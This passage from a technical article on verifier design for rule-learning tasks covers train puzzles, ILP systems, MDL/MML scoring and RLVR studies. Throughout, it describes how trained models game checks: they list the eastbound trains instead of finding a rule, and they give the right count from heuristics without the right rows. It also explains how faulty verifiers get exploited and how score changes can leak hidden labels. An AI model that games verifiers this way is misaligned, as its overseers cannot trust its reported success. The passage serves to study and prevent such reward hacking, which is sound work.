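The first line covers only train0, the second only train1 and the third only train2. If train0 becomes iso_t0 and its cars get new names, it still has a long blue car, so the first line still covers it. The other two lines also still cover their trains after renaming, and no line covers a westbound train under any names. The hypothesis therefore gets full marks on both checks, and IPT counts it as a rule that the model found.

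The hypothesis misclassifies new trains travelling in either direction. A train with a long red car and a short yellow car travels east, but none of the three lines covers it. A train with a long blue car and a short yellow car travels west, but the first line covers it, so it is classified as eastbound. Suppose each new train has two cars with random lengths and random colours from the benchmark's five, and the tester picks equal numbers travelling east and west. The hypothesis then covers one third of the eastbound trains and correctly leaves out 25/64, or 39%, of the westbound ones. Its accuracy is about 36%, lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

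Answers like this are easier to construct in the hard tier, where the cars have more properties. Colour, length, wall, roof and wheels alone allow 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 200 kinds of car. A task at level 20 has sixteen westbound trains of at most six cars each, so together they contain at most 96 of the 200 kinds. If the properties vary independently, an eastbound train with five cars has about a 99% chance of containing a car unlike any westbound one. A hypothesis that describes one such car for each eastbound train would pass. Written as a single rule with semicolons, it would also match the prompt's format.

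Neither the benchmark results nor the training runs measure how often models do this. In the run with the isomorphic reward, such an answer would have raised both scores equally and left the gap at zero. In the error analysis in *SLR*, about 20% of the answers had eight or more conditions, and 14% of those long answers counted as correct. Some of these correct answers may be clumsy versions of the right rule, and others may be lists of this kind. Running them on new trains would show which are which.

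### Heuristics in scheduling and subsequence tasks

A verifier can also reward a method that is roughly right for new cases but differs from the intended one. Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, using two problems that have exact solutions. Their main experiments trained a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same group-based update as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

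In the subsequence problem, the model gets a column of numbers and must pick the longest series of rows in which the numbers keep rising from top to bottom. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is rows 3, 4 and 5, with a length of 3. In the scheduling problem, the model gets the start and end times of several activities and must choose as many as possible without overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by end time and takes each one in turn unless it clashes with those already chosen. Alam and Rastogi kept only problems with one best solution and tested the model on lengths that weren't in the training data.

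The model had to state both the rows it chose and how many there were, but the first reward depended only on the number. Alam and Rastogi drew 256 answers to each test problem and took the most common one. In the subsequence problem, the trained model gave the right number of rows 58% of the time but the right rows only 8%. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. A small bonus for keeping the reasoning section restored its length, and nearly every answer then contained Python code, but the model didn't work through that code to get its result.

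To find out where the numbers came from, Alam and Rastogi trained a separate statistical model to predict the language model's answers from simple features of the input, such as how often the next number is higher. The features explained 74% of the variation in the RLVR-trained model's answers and none of the variation in the original model's. They conclude that RLVR strengthened heuristics. The prediction test is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the features are themselves approximate solutions to the problem and would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem exactly. The difference between 58% and 8% is more convincing, because a model that had found the right series could have listed its rows.

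Unlike enumerations, these heuristics work on new cases. Rewarding only the number still improved the model's answers for the number on test problems with new lengths. A designer who tested only the number would have seen real progress on unseen problems. Testing the rows as well showed that little of this progress came from finding the series.

Rewarding the exact rows raised the share of correct row lists from 8% to 42% in the subsequence problem. In the scheduling problem, the number-only reward had already raised it from 0.4% to 34%, and the stricter reward brought it to 72%. Even then, the model's written steps didn't match the standard method. It often began with a list of activities that it called sorted, but the list was in the right order only 2% of the time, so the model must usually have found the schedule another way.

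Alam and Rastogi then rewarded the sorting step alone, and accuracy on the full problem fell almost to zero. The model had learned to give the whole sorted list as its final answer without removing the overlapping activities. It recovered when they switched to rewarding the correct number after 10 updates, but after 30 updates on the sorting reward, it no longer improved even on its training problems.

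## Choosing examples: negatives, fresh cases and counterexamples

If a hypothesis gets an example wrong, that example rules it out, however short the hypothesis is and whatever language it uses. The designer of a check can therefore rule out hypotheses just by choosing which examples the learner sees and which ones the verifier keeps back.

### What one example rules out

A failed test also rules out untested hypotheses. If a hypothesis covers a negative example, every more general hypothesis covers it too. If a hypothesis misses a positive example, so does every more specific one. After each failure, the ILP system Popper, which Cropper and Morel (2020) present in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, removes the corresponding more general or more specific hypotheses from its search.

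Cropper and Morel illustrate this with eight candidate programs for finding the last letter of a word. The positives are the true statements that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" in e. The negatives are the false statements that "emma" ends in m and "james" in e. The first candidate returns the first letter and misses both positives, so Popper drops it and two programs that add conditions to it. The second candidate returns the second letter, which covers the negative about "emma", so Popper drops it and two programs that add another rule to it. Two programs are left. Popper tests the one that reverses the word and takes the first letter, and it passes, so Popper has tested only three of the eight programs.

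In the train task, the westbound trains rule out the hypothesis "every train is eastbound", but not a hypothesis that just lists the eastbound trains. More positive examples don't rule out the list either if the learner sees them before it answers, because it can add each one to the list.

### Learning without negatives

Many data sets record only positive examples. One way to get negatives is to extend the closed-world assumption to the examples, so that any statement missing from the list of positives counts as false. This is safe when the list is complete. For example, a word has only one last letter, so pairing "machine" with e also rules out the other 25 letters. Tests of ordinary programs include negatives in the same way, since a program that returns m for "machine" fails.

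The closed-world assumption does harm when the list of positives is incomplete. Suppose someone recorded only five of the ten eastbound trains. The other fifteen trains then count as negatives, although five of them travel east. The red-car rule covers five positives and five supposed negatives, so Aleph's default score is 5 − 5 = 0. A list of the five recorded trains is complete and consistent, so the enumeration does better on the check than the correct rule. A verifier with an incomplete answer key has the same fault.

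Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some classes of sets cannot be learned from positive examples alone. In his setting, the learner receives an endless sequence of positives in which every positive eventually appears. It states a hypothesis after each one, and it succeeds if from some point on it keeps the same correct hypothesis. No learner can succeed on every member of a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. Muggleton notes that even the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, are not learnable in this sense.

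The argument assumes that there are infinitely many trains and that either all of them are eastbound or only those on some finite list are. We show the learner train0 repeatedly until it settles on the list that contains only train0. It must eventually do so, because that list may be the truth. We then add train1 and repeat both until the learner settles on the list of two, then add train2, and so on. The full sequence includes every train, so every train is eastbound, but the learner has changed its hypothesis infinitely often.

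Positive examples alone thus can't settle the choice between an enumeration and the overgeneral rule. If the sequence also contains negatives, the learner can go through a fixed list of candidates and keep the first one that fits all the examples so far. Some example eventually contradicts each wrong candidate ahead of the right one. Muggleton's scoring formula for positive-only data meets a weaker standard than Gold's. With randomly drawn examples, each wrong hypothesis eventually scores below the true one, but no finite number of examples guarantees this for all the overly specific hypotheses at once.

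### How many fresh cases a wrong rule survives

An enumeration passes because the learner has seen every example in the test. Drawing the test cases after the learner has answered removes this advantage. A hypothesis that mislabels a share e of all possible cases labels n independent random cases correctly with probability (1 − e)^n. If a rule is wrong on 10% of cases, 44 fresh cases bring its chance of passing below 1%, since 0.9^44 is about 0.0097.

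| Share of cases the hypothesis gets wrong | Example | Fresh cases for a chance of passing below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | The three attribute combinations in the six-train puzzle | 5 |
| 50% | A list of names, if half of the new trains travel east | 7 |
| 10% | A list of names, if one new train in ten travels east | 44 |
| 1% | | 459 |
| 0.1% | | 4,603 |

The designer can also choose the mix of cases. A hypothesis that just lists the old eastbound trains by name fails on any new eastbound train, so a test that always includes new trains going in both directions catches it immediately.

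The calculation assumes that someone fixed the hypothesis before drawing the cases. A learner that tries many hypotheses on the same cases has more chances to find a wrong one that passes. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, state a bound that allows for this. The learner gives every program a probability p before seeing any data. If N random cases are available, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that labels all of them correctly has an error of at most

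(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With δ = 1%, a program with a prior probability of one in a million needs 185 cases to bring the bound below 10%. Searching among a million equally probable programs therefore takes about four times as many cases as testing a single one.

### What weakens fresh cases in training

The error share e depends on where the cases come from. Suppose the program that generates the trains paints only short cars red. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and red" then agrees with the red-car rule on every train the program can produce, so no number of fresh cases can separate them. Rare cases cause a milder form of the problem, since a rule that fails on one train in a thousand passes 44 random cases 96% of the time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) similarly notes that when agents write a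 Python model of an unfamiliar game, the model may reproduce all the recorded moves and still be wrong about moves that nobody has made.

Cases also stop being fresh if the verifier keeps using them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one RLVR run made about 200,000 verifier calls in 13 passes through its training tasks. That verifier checked proofs about programs, but a verifier with hidden examples would be called as often, and each score would reveal something about those examples.

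Suppose the verifier tests every answer to one puzzle on the same twenty hidden trains, train20 to train39, and returns the fraction labelled correctly. Adding the fact eastbound(train20) to an answer that doesn't cover that train raises the score by 1/20 if the train travels east and lowers it by 1/20 if it travels west. Twenty such changes reveal all the labels, and the model can then list the eastbound hidden trains too. An all-or-nothing score reveals much less. If ten of the twenty trains travel east, there are 184,756 possible lists of ten, and only one earns the reward.

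Training updates can have a similar effect on a language model, even though it keeps no record of such experiments. On every pass, they reinforce answers that fit the visible examples and also happen to fit the hidden ones. Renaming the hidden trains prevents the model from learning their labels by name, but training can still favour a wrong rule that happens to classify all twenty correctly.

Indirect evidence suggests that such a consistent error is worse than an intermittent one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty verifiers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. But when a verifier always accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When another verifier accepted any answer that contained the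 word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, and that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time.

If the hidden set is fixed, a wrong rule that passes once passes every time. If the verifier instead draws ten new cases for each answer, a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases passes only about 35% of the time, while the correct rule always passes. Even a few new cases give the correct rule a higher average reward. Egashira and colleagues didn't test redrawn cases, so the benefit for training is an inference from their results.

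A fixed check doesn't always do noticeable damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred generated tests per task. In the main model, the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but after 400 steps the two groups of runs differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets also stayed level. Zhang concludes that the sparse tests rewarded mistakes the models already made but didn't lead them to make more. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. Both sets of tests were fixed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of introducing new tests during training.

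### The counterexample loop

Random cases are an inefficient way to find a rare error. A program that knows the correct rule can look for a case that the hypothesis gets wrong. Program synthesis has a standard procedure for this, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Overfitting in Synthesis* as an exchange between a learner and an oracle, which can check a program against a full specification:

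1. The learner proposes a candidate that fits all the examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. The oracle either proves the candidate correct or returns a counterexample, which is a case that the candidate gets wrong.
3. The counterexample joins the examples, and the learner proposes a new candidate.
4. The loop ends when the oracle accepts a candidate or the time runs out.

On the train task, the learner might begin with the twenty labelled trains and propose the list from eastbound(train0) to eastbound(train9). The oracle knows the red-car rule, so it builds a new train with a red car:

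```
has_car(train20, car20_1).   car_color(car20_1, red).
```

The rule classifies train20 as eastbound but the list doesn't cover it, so one round is enough to reject the list. However, a learner that may write any list can add eastbound(train20) and wait for the oracle to build train21. The loop never accepts such a list, but it doesn't make the learner look for a rule either. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its next candidate, for example by trying short ones first. A reward for a single answer avoids this problem because the model can't repair its list after seeing the counterexample.

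The oracle can also use the candidate's own conditions to find errors in it. For example, it can test the attribute answer to the six-train puzzle by taking the first line and building a train whose only car is long and blue. This method can also find errors that random trains would rarely reveal. If a rule is wrong on one train in a thousand, a random search needs a thousand trains on average to find a counterexample, but a search that starts from the rule's conditions may need only one.

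The number of rounds depends on how many wrong candidates fit the examples. In one problem that Padhi and colleagues studied, the number rose from 19 to 88 as they gave the learner a richer language.

Two recent systems bring a version of the loop into reinforcement learning by training a second model to write tests for code. *ATGen* (2025) trains its test writer on programs that pass the writer's current test but are still wrong. In *Code-A1* (2026), the test writer earns reward for valid tests that expose faults in another model's code. The system also stores the tests that earlier programs failed and uses them to check for old faults. *Code-A1* uses separate models because a single model that sees its own code can write trivial tests for easy reward. Neither system has an oracle that can prove a program correct, so code with a fault that the test writer never finds can keep earning reward.

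### Choosing the most informative query

When no program can label new cases, a person or an experiment has to, and choosing the cases carefully reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose eight equally probable rules still fit the examples. If four of them classify a new train as eastbound and four as westbound, its label eliminates four rules. Three trains that each split the remaining rules in half are enough to identify the correct one. If only one of the eight rules classifies the train as eastbound, the label will probably eliminate just that rule.

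If the surviving rules give a probability q that a train travels east, its label gives −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information on average. An even split gives 1 bit, and a split of one against seven gives 0.54. The learner asks for the label of the train with the highest value, removes the rules that the label contradicts, and repeats.

This saves labels only if the learner has some reason to prefer certain hypotheses. In the article-reading example, 2,048 divisions fitted the observations. Each answer about one of the eleven unseen kinds of article halves the number that remain, so the learner has to ask about all eleven kinds to identify the division.

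Chan and Cotterell use a language model to supply the preferences. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of possible inputs without asking for their outputs.
2. Have the language model write many programs that might explain the examples, and discard those that don't fit them. The rest all start with the same weight, so behaviour that the model's programs often share gets more weight in total.
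3. Run every program on every input, and group the programs whose outputs are all the same.
4. Ask for the correct output on the input that best separates the groups, and remove the programs that got it wrong. If too few remain, have the model write a new set with the new examples in its prompt, and weight each program that fits by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one.
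5. Stop when one group has more than half of the total weight, and return a program from it.

If every answer is sure to give at least γ bits of information and the correct group starts with a weight p of at most one half, the exact form of the method stops after at most log₂(1/(2p))/γ + 1 queries. For p = 1/1,024 and γ = 1, that is 10 queries. This limit doesn't depend on the error e that the user will accept, whereas the number of random cases needed grows in proportion to 1/e. The method still needs many inputs, but it needs outputs for only a few of them. It may return the wrong group if one with more initial weight than the correct group fits all the answers.

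Chan and Cotterell tested the method on 1,114 Python functions from the CodeARC benchmark, with a limit of 30 input-output examples per function. They compared it with an agent in which the same language model chose its own queries and decided when to stop. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons.

| Language model | Starting examples | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, new method | Examples used, agent | Examples used, new method |
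|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The method did better with five of the six models and worse with Ministral-8B. Choosing the most informative input reduced the number of rounds, but final accuracy was about the same as with other ways of choosing. The main weakness was the models' overconfidence. The group with the most initial weight was correct far less often than its weight implied, so the method often stopped early with a wrong program.

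Agents that explore an unfamiliar environment can choose their own cases too. In *Schema* (2026), an agent writes a program that describes how its environment works. It then uses the program to reach a situation that tests a suspected mechanism and compares the result with the prediction.

### Fresh cases for generated tasks

Fresh cases are easiest to produce when a program generates the tasks, because the program already has the rule needed to label them. The generator behind SLR-Bench could label 44 more trains after the model has answered. In the two training runs by Helff and colleagues, the verifiers scored answers on either the original trains or renamed copies, never on new trains.

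*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a reward that uses unseen cases. One language model both sets and solves the tasks. To set a task, it is given an existing program and writes several inputs and a short message about the program. Python computes the outputs. The solver is given the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that produces the right outputs for the hidden half. *Absolute Zero* hides these pairs to discourage programs that use if-statements to enumerate the known cases. Because the model being trained also writes the hidden inputs, they may miss the same unusual cases that its programs miss.

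Each task needs new cases of its own, even when the tasks themselves are new. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 generators, each with its own verifier, for problems such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku. When a model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems from a generator, the generator starts to produce harder ones. Training on all 400 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.5 points with more than three times the computing power. An endless supply of problems prevents the model from memorizing their answers. But if every problem were a new train puzzle with an extensional check, a list of that puzzle's eastbound trains would still earn full reward.

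Fresh cases can also penalize a sensible answer, because the visible examples may not be enough to identify the rule. The formula (1 − e)^n also applies to the visible examples, so a wrong rule that mislabels half of all trains has a 25% chance of fitting two random trains and about a one in a million chance of fitting twenty. Among a thousand such rules, about 250 would fit a puzzle with two trains, and probably none would fit one with twenty. The message in *Absolute Zero* helps by giving the solver more information about the program. As *Countdown-Code* notes for programs, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

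The extra computation is small if the rule is simple. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), programs check a model's counterexamples to mathematical statements, and the median check took 132 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 512 answers would take 68 seconds one after another, or about one second on 64 processors. By comparison, Helff and colleagues' training took almost six minutes per step, with 500 steps running for about 48 hours on 64 high-end graphics processors.

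Labeling takes far more work when no generator can compute the labels from the rule. Testing one answer to each of a thousand tasks on 44 fresh cases takes 44,000 labels, and using new cases for every answer in training would multiply that number. A designer might therefore use this check on only some training steps and one that needs less labeling on the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse took a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that the faulty verifier rewarded.

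## Preferring short hypotheses: how compression is calculated and when it fails

A list of examples grows with every new example, while a rule stays the same length, so measuring length can distinguish them without new labels. ILP systems have done this since the late 1980s, but they differ in how they measure length and penalize errors. These differences determine which degenerate hypotheses a measure excludes.

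### Occam compression

The Occam compression of a hypothesis is the length of the examples minus the length of the hypothesis. It is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations. Muggleton defines both lengths in bits, though his systems use rougher counts. Cigol counts predicates, constants and other function symbols, and Progol counts atoms.

Measured in atoms, the ten positive examples of the train task have length 10 and the red-car rule has length 3, so the rule's compression is 7. The list of eastbound trains is identical to the positive examples, so its compression is 0. The ten attribute combinations contain 40 atoms, so their compression is −30.

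Compression can also express a probability. Suppose that before seeing any data, the learner gives a hypothesis of L bits a probability proportional to 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves it. If two hypotheses both entail the examples, the examples don't change the ratio between their probabilities. Muggleton concludes that a hypothesis with a compression of k bits is 2^k times as probable as the bare list. If an atom takes 5 bits, the red-car rule saves 35 bits, which makes it about 34 billion times as probable as the list. This figure comes entirely from the assumed starting probabilities, so a different code would give a different one.

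### Progol's score for one rule

Progol scores each rule that it considers with the formula

f = p − n − c − h.

Here p is the number of positive examples the rule covers, n is the number of negative examples it covers, and c is the number of conditions it has. h is the smallest number of conditions the rule still needs before it can produce its output. A rule about trains has no output, so h is 0. A rule for finding the last letter of a word must output that letter. If its only condition so far removes the first letter, it still needs a condition that gives the letter to return, so h is 1.

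The red-car rule scores 10 − 0 − 2 − 0 = 8, and the long-car rule scores 7 − 4 − 2 − 0 = 1. Because c excludes the rule's conclusion, a rule that covers no negatives scores one more than the number of atoms it saves.

Progol also uses the formula to determine when to stop searching. Adding a condition can't increase p, so no rule that Progol reaches by adding conditions can score more than p − c − h. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a car" scores −1, but its limit is 9, so Progol keeps adding conditions to it and finds the red-car rule. Once all the remaining rules have at least two conditions, none of them can score more than 8, and the search can end.

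Within the user's limits, this procedure finds the best rule for one example at a time, but rules chosen one by one don't always form the best set. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores whole hypotheses.

### The MDL cost of a whole hypothesis

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total includes the hypothesis itself and whatever else a reader would need to recover the data from it. Hocquette and colleagues use a simple version:

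cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives.

A literal is an atom or its negation. A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it does not cover. The learner selects the hypothesis with the lowest cost.

| Answer | Size | Positives missed | Negatives covered | MDL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-car rule | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
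| A car has a recorded load | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Number in the name is below ten | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| List of the ten eastbound trains | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No rule at all | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-car rule | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-car rule with seven exceptions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every train is eastbound | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Ten combinations of attributes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Four answers tie with an MDL cost of 10. Naming an exception adds one literal and removes one error, so the cost stays the same. The full list likewise has the same cost as no rule. Two answers that pass an extensional check therefore score no better under MDL than giving no rule.

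The cost also determines how many exceptions to tolerate. If someone mislabels one train, the red-car rule costs 3 + 1 = 4 and still beats every list. A rule that also fits the mislabeled train would have a lower cost only if it used no more literals than the red-car rule.

Hocquette and colleagues' system, MaxSynth, is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost hypothesis given enough time. It generates small programs, tests them, and passes the useful ones to a solver that searches for the lowest-cost combination. It also discards programs that can't be part of the answer. For example, the long-car rule covers seven positives, so any more specific version with more than seven literals would add more to the cost than it could remove. On one task, this pruning cut the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136.

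MaxSynth was compared with Popper, which at the time accepted no false positives, on 42 tasks, most of which had some wrong labels. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate on 25 tasks and significantly less accurate on 4. On one game task with 30% of the labels changed at random, MaxSynth's accuracy stayed above 90%, while Popper's and Aleph's fell below 55%.

One of its failures occurred on noise-free data, in a task to infer the rules of a game called Minimal Decay from records of play. A program with 11 literals fitted all the examples and was 100% accurate on new ones. MaxSynth instead returned a program with 5 literals and 2 errors, because 5 + 2 is less than 11. That program was only 75% accurate. MaxSynth had in effect treated two correct examples as noise. If the shorter program's errors grew in proportion to the data, the right program would have the lower total once there were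 more than three times as many examples.

### How many examples a rule needs

The same problem affects the train task when there are few trains. With n eastbound trains, the list has length n and the red-car rule always has length 3. The rule is shorter than the list when there are four or more trains, the same length when there are three, and longer when there are one or two.

Longer rules need more examples. A condition on a car also needs has_car to link the car to its train. A rule with k conditions therefore has k + 2 atoms if they all concern one car, and 2k + 1 if each concerns a different car. Applied to the four tiers of SLR-Bench, this gives the following comparison for rules made of plain conditions, without counting or negation:

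| Tier | Atoms in the list | Atoms in the correct rule | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–3 | 3–5 | never the rule |
| Easy | 3–6 | 3–7 | either |
| Medium | 7–11 | 4–11 | either |
| Hard | 12–16 | 6–11 | always the rule |

A designer who rejected every answer at least as long as the list would reject the correct rule throughout the basic tier. The measure is more useful in the upper two tiers, where Helff and colleagues found most of the enumerations.

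### Why short hypotheses tend to hold for new cases

Learning theory gives a reason to trust a short hypothesis that fits many examples. There are few short hypotheses, since at most 2^k can have a description of k bits or fewer, and each wrong one has only a small chance of fitting many random examples. A short hypothesis that does fit them is therefore probably close to correct.

Blumer and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in 1987. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a version that amounts to Chan and Cotterell's bound with the prior probability p set to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest hypothesis that fits all n examples. The limit on its error is then

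(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

At 5 bits per atom, the red-car rule is 15 bits long. With twenty random trains and δ = 5%, the bound is (10.4 + 3.0)/20 = 0.67. The theorem guarantees only that the rule is wrong on at most 67% of new trains, although its true error is zero. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 134 trains. If a rule is chosen in advance and then tested on twenty fresh trains, the bound is about 15%.

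The bound is loose because it adds up the chances that each wrong hypothesis survives, even though many of them would fail on the same trains. It is more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows with hypothesis length than for certifying a particular answer.

### Telling patterns from chance

Compression can also serve as a significance test, a check on whether a pattern could easily have arisen by chance. In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992) objected that the tests ILP had inherited from simpler kinds of learning did not account for how relevant the background knowledge was. Their alternative compares the lengths of the input and output tapes of a Turing machine, an idealized computer. The input tape contains the hypothesis and the proofs that derive the examples from it, and the output tape contains the examples. The hypothesis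 compresses the data if the input is shorter than the output. If a label is wrong, the input must also include a code that corrects it.

In three domains, positive compression picked out more significant rules than other tests did. The method also reliably identified noise that the researchers had added, because random labels have no pattern that would shorten their description.

In the train task, colour, length, wall, roof and wheels have 16 values between them, so there are 16 rules of the form "a train is eastbound if it has a car with this value". There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty trains travel east. The chance that any of the 16 rules fits a random choice is at most 16/184,756, or about one in 11,500. With six trains, three in each direction, there are only 20 ways to choose, and the 16 rules could fit up to 80% of them, so a short rule that fits six trains is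 weak evidence of a pattern.

### Data with few or no negatives

Choosing the rule with the lowest MDL cost works only when there are enough positive and negative examples. With only positive examples, "every train is eastbound" has an MDL cost of 1 and the red-car rule has an MDL cost of 3, so MDL selects the overgeneral rule however many trains there are. Cigol had this problem.

Even a few negative examples may not be enough to rule out the overgeneral rule. If 19 of the 20 trains travel east, that rule makes one error and scores 2, which is still better than the red-car rule's score. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, address this by giving each example its own penalty. A hypothesis's score is its length plus the penalties for the examples it gets wrong. If the westbound train has a penalty of 19, the overgeneral rule scores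 20. If an example has an infinite penalty, the hypothesis must get it right.

Weights can't help when there are no negatives at all, but Muggleton's correction for covering too much can. If g is the share of all possible cases that the hypothesis covers, and m is the number of positive examples, its compression in bits is approximately

length of the examples − length of the hypothesis + m log₂(1 − g).

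The last term is zero for a hypothesis that covers almost nothing, and it falls without limit as g approaches 1. The table applies the formula to ten eastbound trains at 5 bits per atom. It assumes that half of all trains have a red car, that 90% have a short car, and that all ten eastbound trains happen to have a short car.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Share of all trains covered | Compression in bits |
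|---|---|---|---|
| A red car | 15 | 50% | 50 − 15 − 10 = 25 |
| A short car | 15 | 90% | 50 − 15 − 33.2 = 1.8 |
| List of the ten trains | 50 | almost 0% | 50 − 50 − 0 = 0 |
| Every train | 5 | 100% | minus infinity |

The correction excludes both degenerate hypotheses. To use it, a designer has to estimate g, which only requires running the hypothesis on a random sample of unlabelled trains and counting how many it covers. Such a sample is often much easier to get than labelled negatives.

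### Measuring the whole message

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) develops a score that covers all these cases with one calculation. Minimum message length (MML) is a close relative of MDL that makes the learner's prior beliefs explicit. An imagined sender transmits a hypothesis and then the examples to a receiver who knows the background facts and all the possible cases. The best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total message.

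The worked example uses a set of digits, with 2 and 5 as positive examples and 3 as a negative one. The background knowledge contains four facts about which digits are prime, five about which are even and five about which are odd. The hypothesis is that a digit belongs to the set if it is prime, which wrongly includes 3.

| Part of the message | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The condition "prime" | −log₂(4/14) | 1.8 |
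| How reliable the rule's two kinds of answer are | a standard code for 0.88 and 0.86 | 6.5 |
| How many examples the rule covers | −log₂ 0.081 | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes are examples | log₂ 4 | 2.0 |
| Their labels, two right and one wrong | −log₂(0.88² × 0.12) | 3.4 |
| Total | | 17.3 |

Sharma and colleagues give a total of 17.5 bits because they count 16 background facts, although they list 14. Longer hypotheses also need bits to encode how their conditions are divided into rules and which variables they use.

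The fourth part of the message excludes the overgeneral rule. Suppose there are 100 possible trains, 50 of them with a red car, and the learner has seen ten eastbound trains. If the hypothesis is that every train is eastbound, the sender must specify which ten of the 100 are examples, which takes 44 bits. The red-car rule narrows the choice to 50 trains, so specifying the ten takes only 33 bits.

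For the list of the ten trains, however, this part of the message takes zero bits, because the list covers exactly the trains in the data. Sharma and colleagues note that the score favors a program that covers only the examples seen, with few or no errors. The bits saved should reappear in the first half of the message, since naming ten trains out of 100 also takes 44 bits. The red-car rule then scores better than the list if it takes fewer than about 11 bits to state. But the published score counts bits for conditions and variables and none for names. In their main experiments, a hypothesis had at most five rules of limited size, which left little room for lists. A designer who applied the score to free-form answers would have to count bits for names too, or the list could score better than the rule.

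In those experiments, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each of 30 tasks and chose the best one by each measure. They then compared the accuracy of the MML and MDL choices, averaging accuracy on positive and negative examples so that a rule that always gave the same answer would get 50%. The two measures did equally well on the standard tasks, and their results also did not differ significantly when the researchers randomly relabelled 10% to 50% of the examples.

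MML did better when examples were few or unbalanced. Its advantage was significant at all eight training set sizes, from 1 example to 500, and largest with a single example, at 6.8 points. Most of that gain came from a prior that encodes a condition in fewer bits if the background contains many facts of its kind. Replacing this prior with a uniform one lowered MML's score by 6.6 points with one example and made no significant difference with more.

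A second experiment used a search program and an approximate version of the score. MML was 9.2 points more accurate than MDL with only positive examples and 25.9 points more accurate with only negative ones. The second gain is probably larger because, with only negative examples, having no rule makes no errors and gets an MDL score of 0, the best possible. A rule can still improve the MML score by covering many other cases, which leaves fewer from which the sender must pick out the negatives.

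Using MML makes the search harder. MaxSynth can prove that it has found a hypothesis with the lowest MDL score, but Sharma and colleagues' program can't prove that it has found the lowest MML score. The user must also state in advance how reliable the rules are likely to be, and the MML score requires a finite set of possible cases.

### Whether shorter hypotheses are more accurate

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity is evidence of truth. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) recounts how Pedro Domingos separated two claims in 1999. The first, which few people dispute, is that if two hypotheses are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is valuable in itself. The second is that if two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, the simpler will probably be more accurate on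 new cases. Domingos argued that the second claim is false in general.

Most of the early evidence came from decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1993 that among trees that fit the data, slightly larger ones often did better than the smallest. Geoffrey Webb reported in 1996 that adding branches to a tree could make it more accurate on new cases without changing its results on the training data. But Esmeir and Markovitch published experiments in 2007 in which smaller trees were more accurate.

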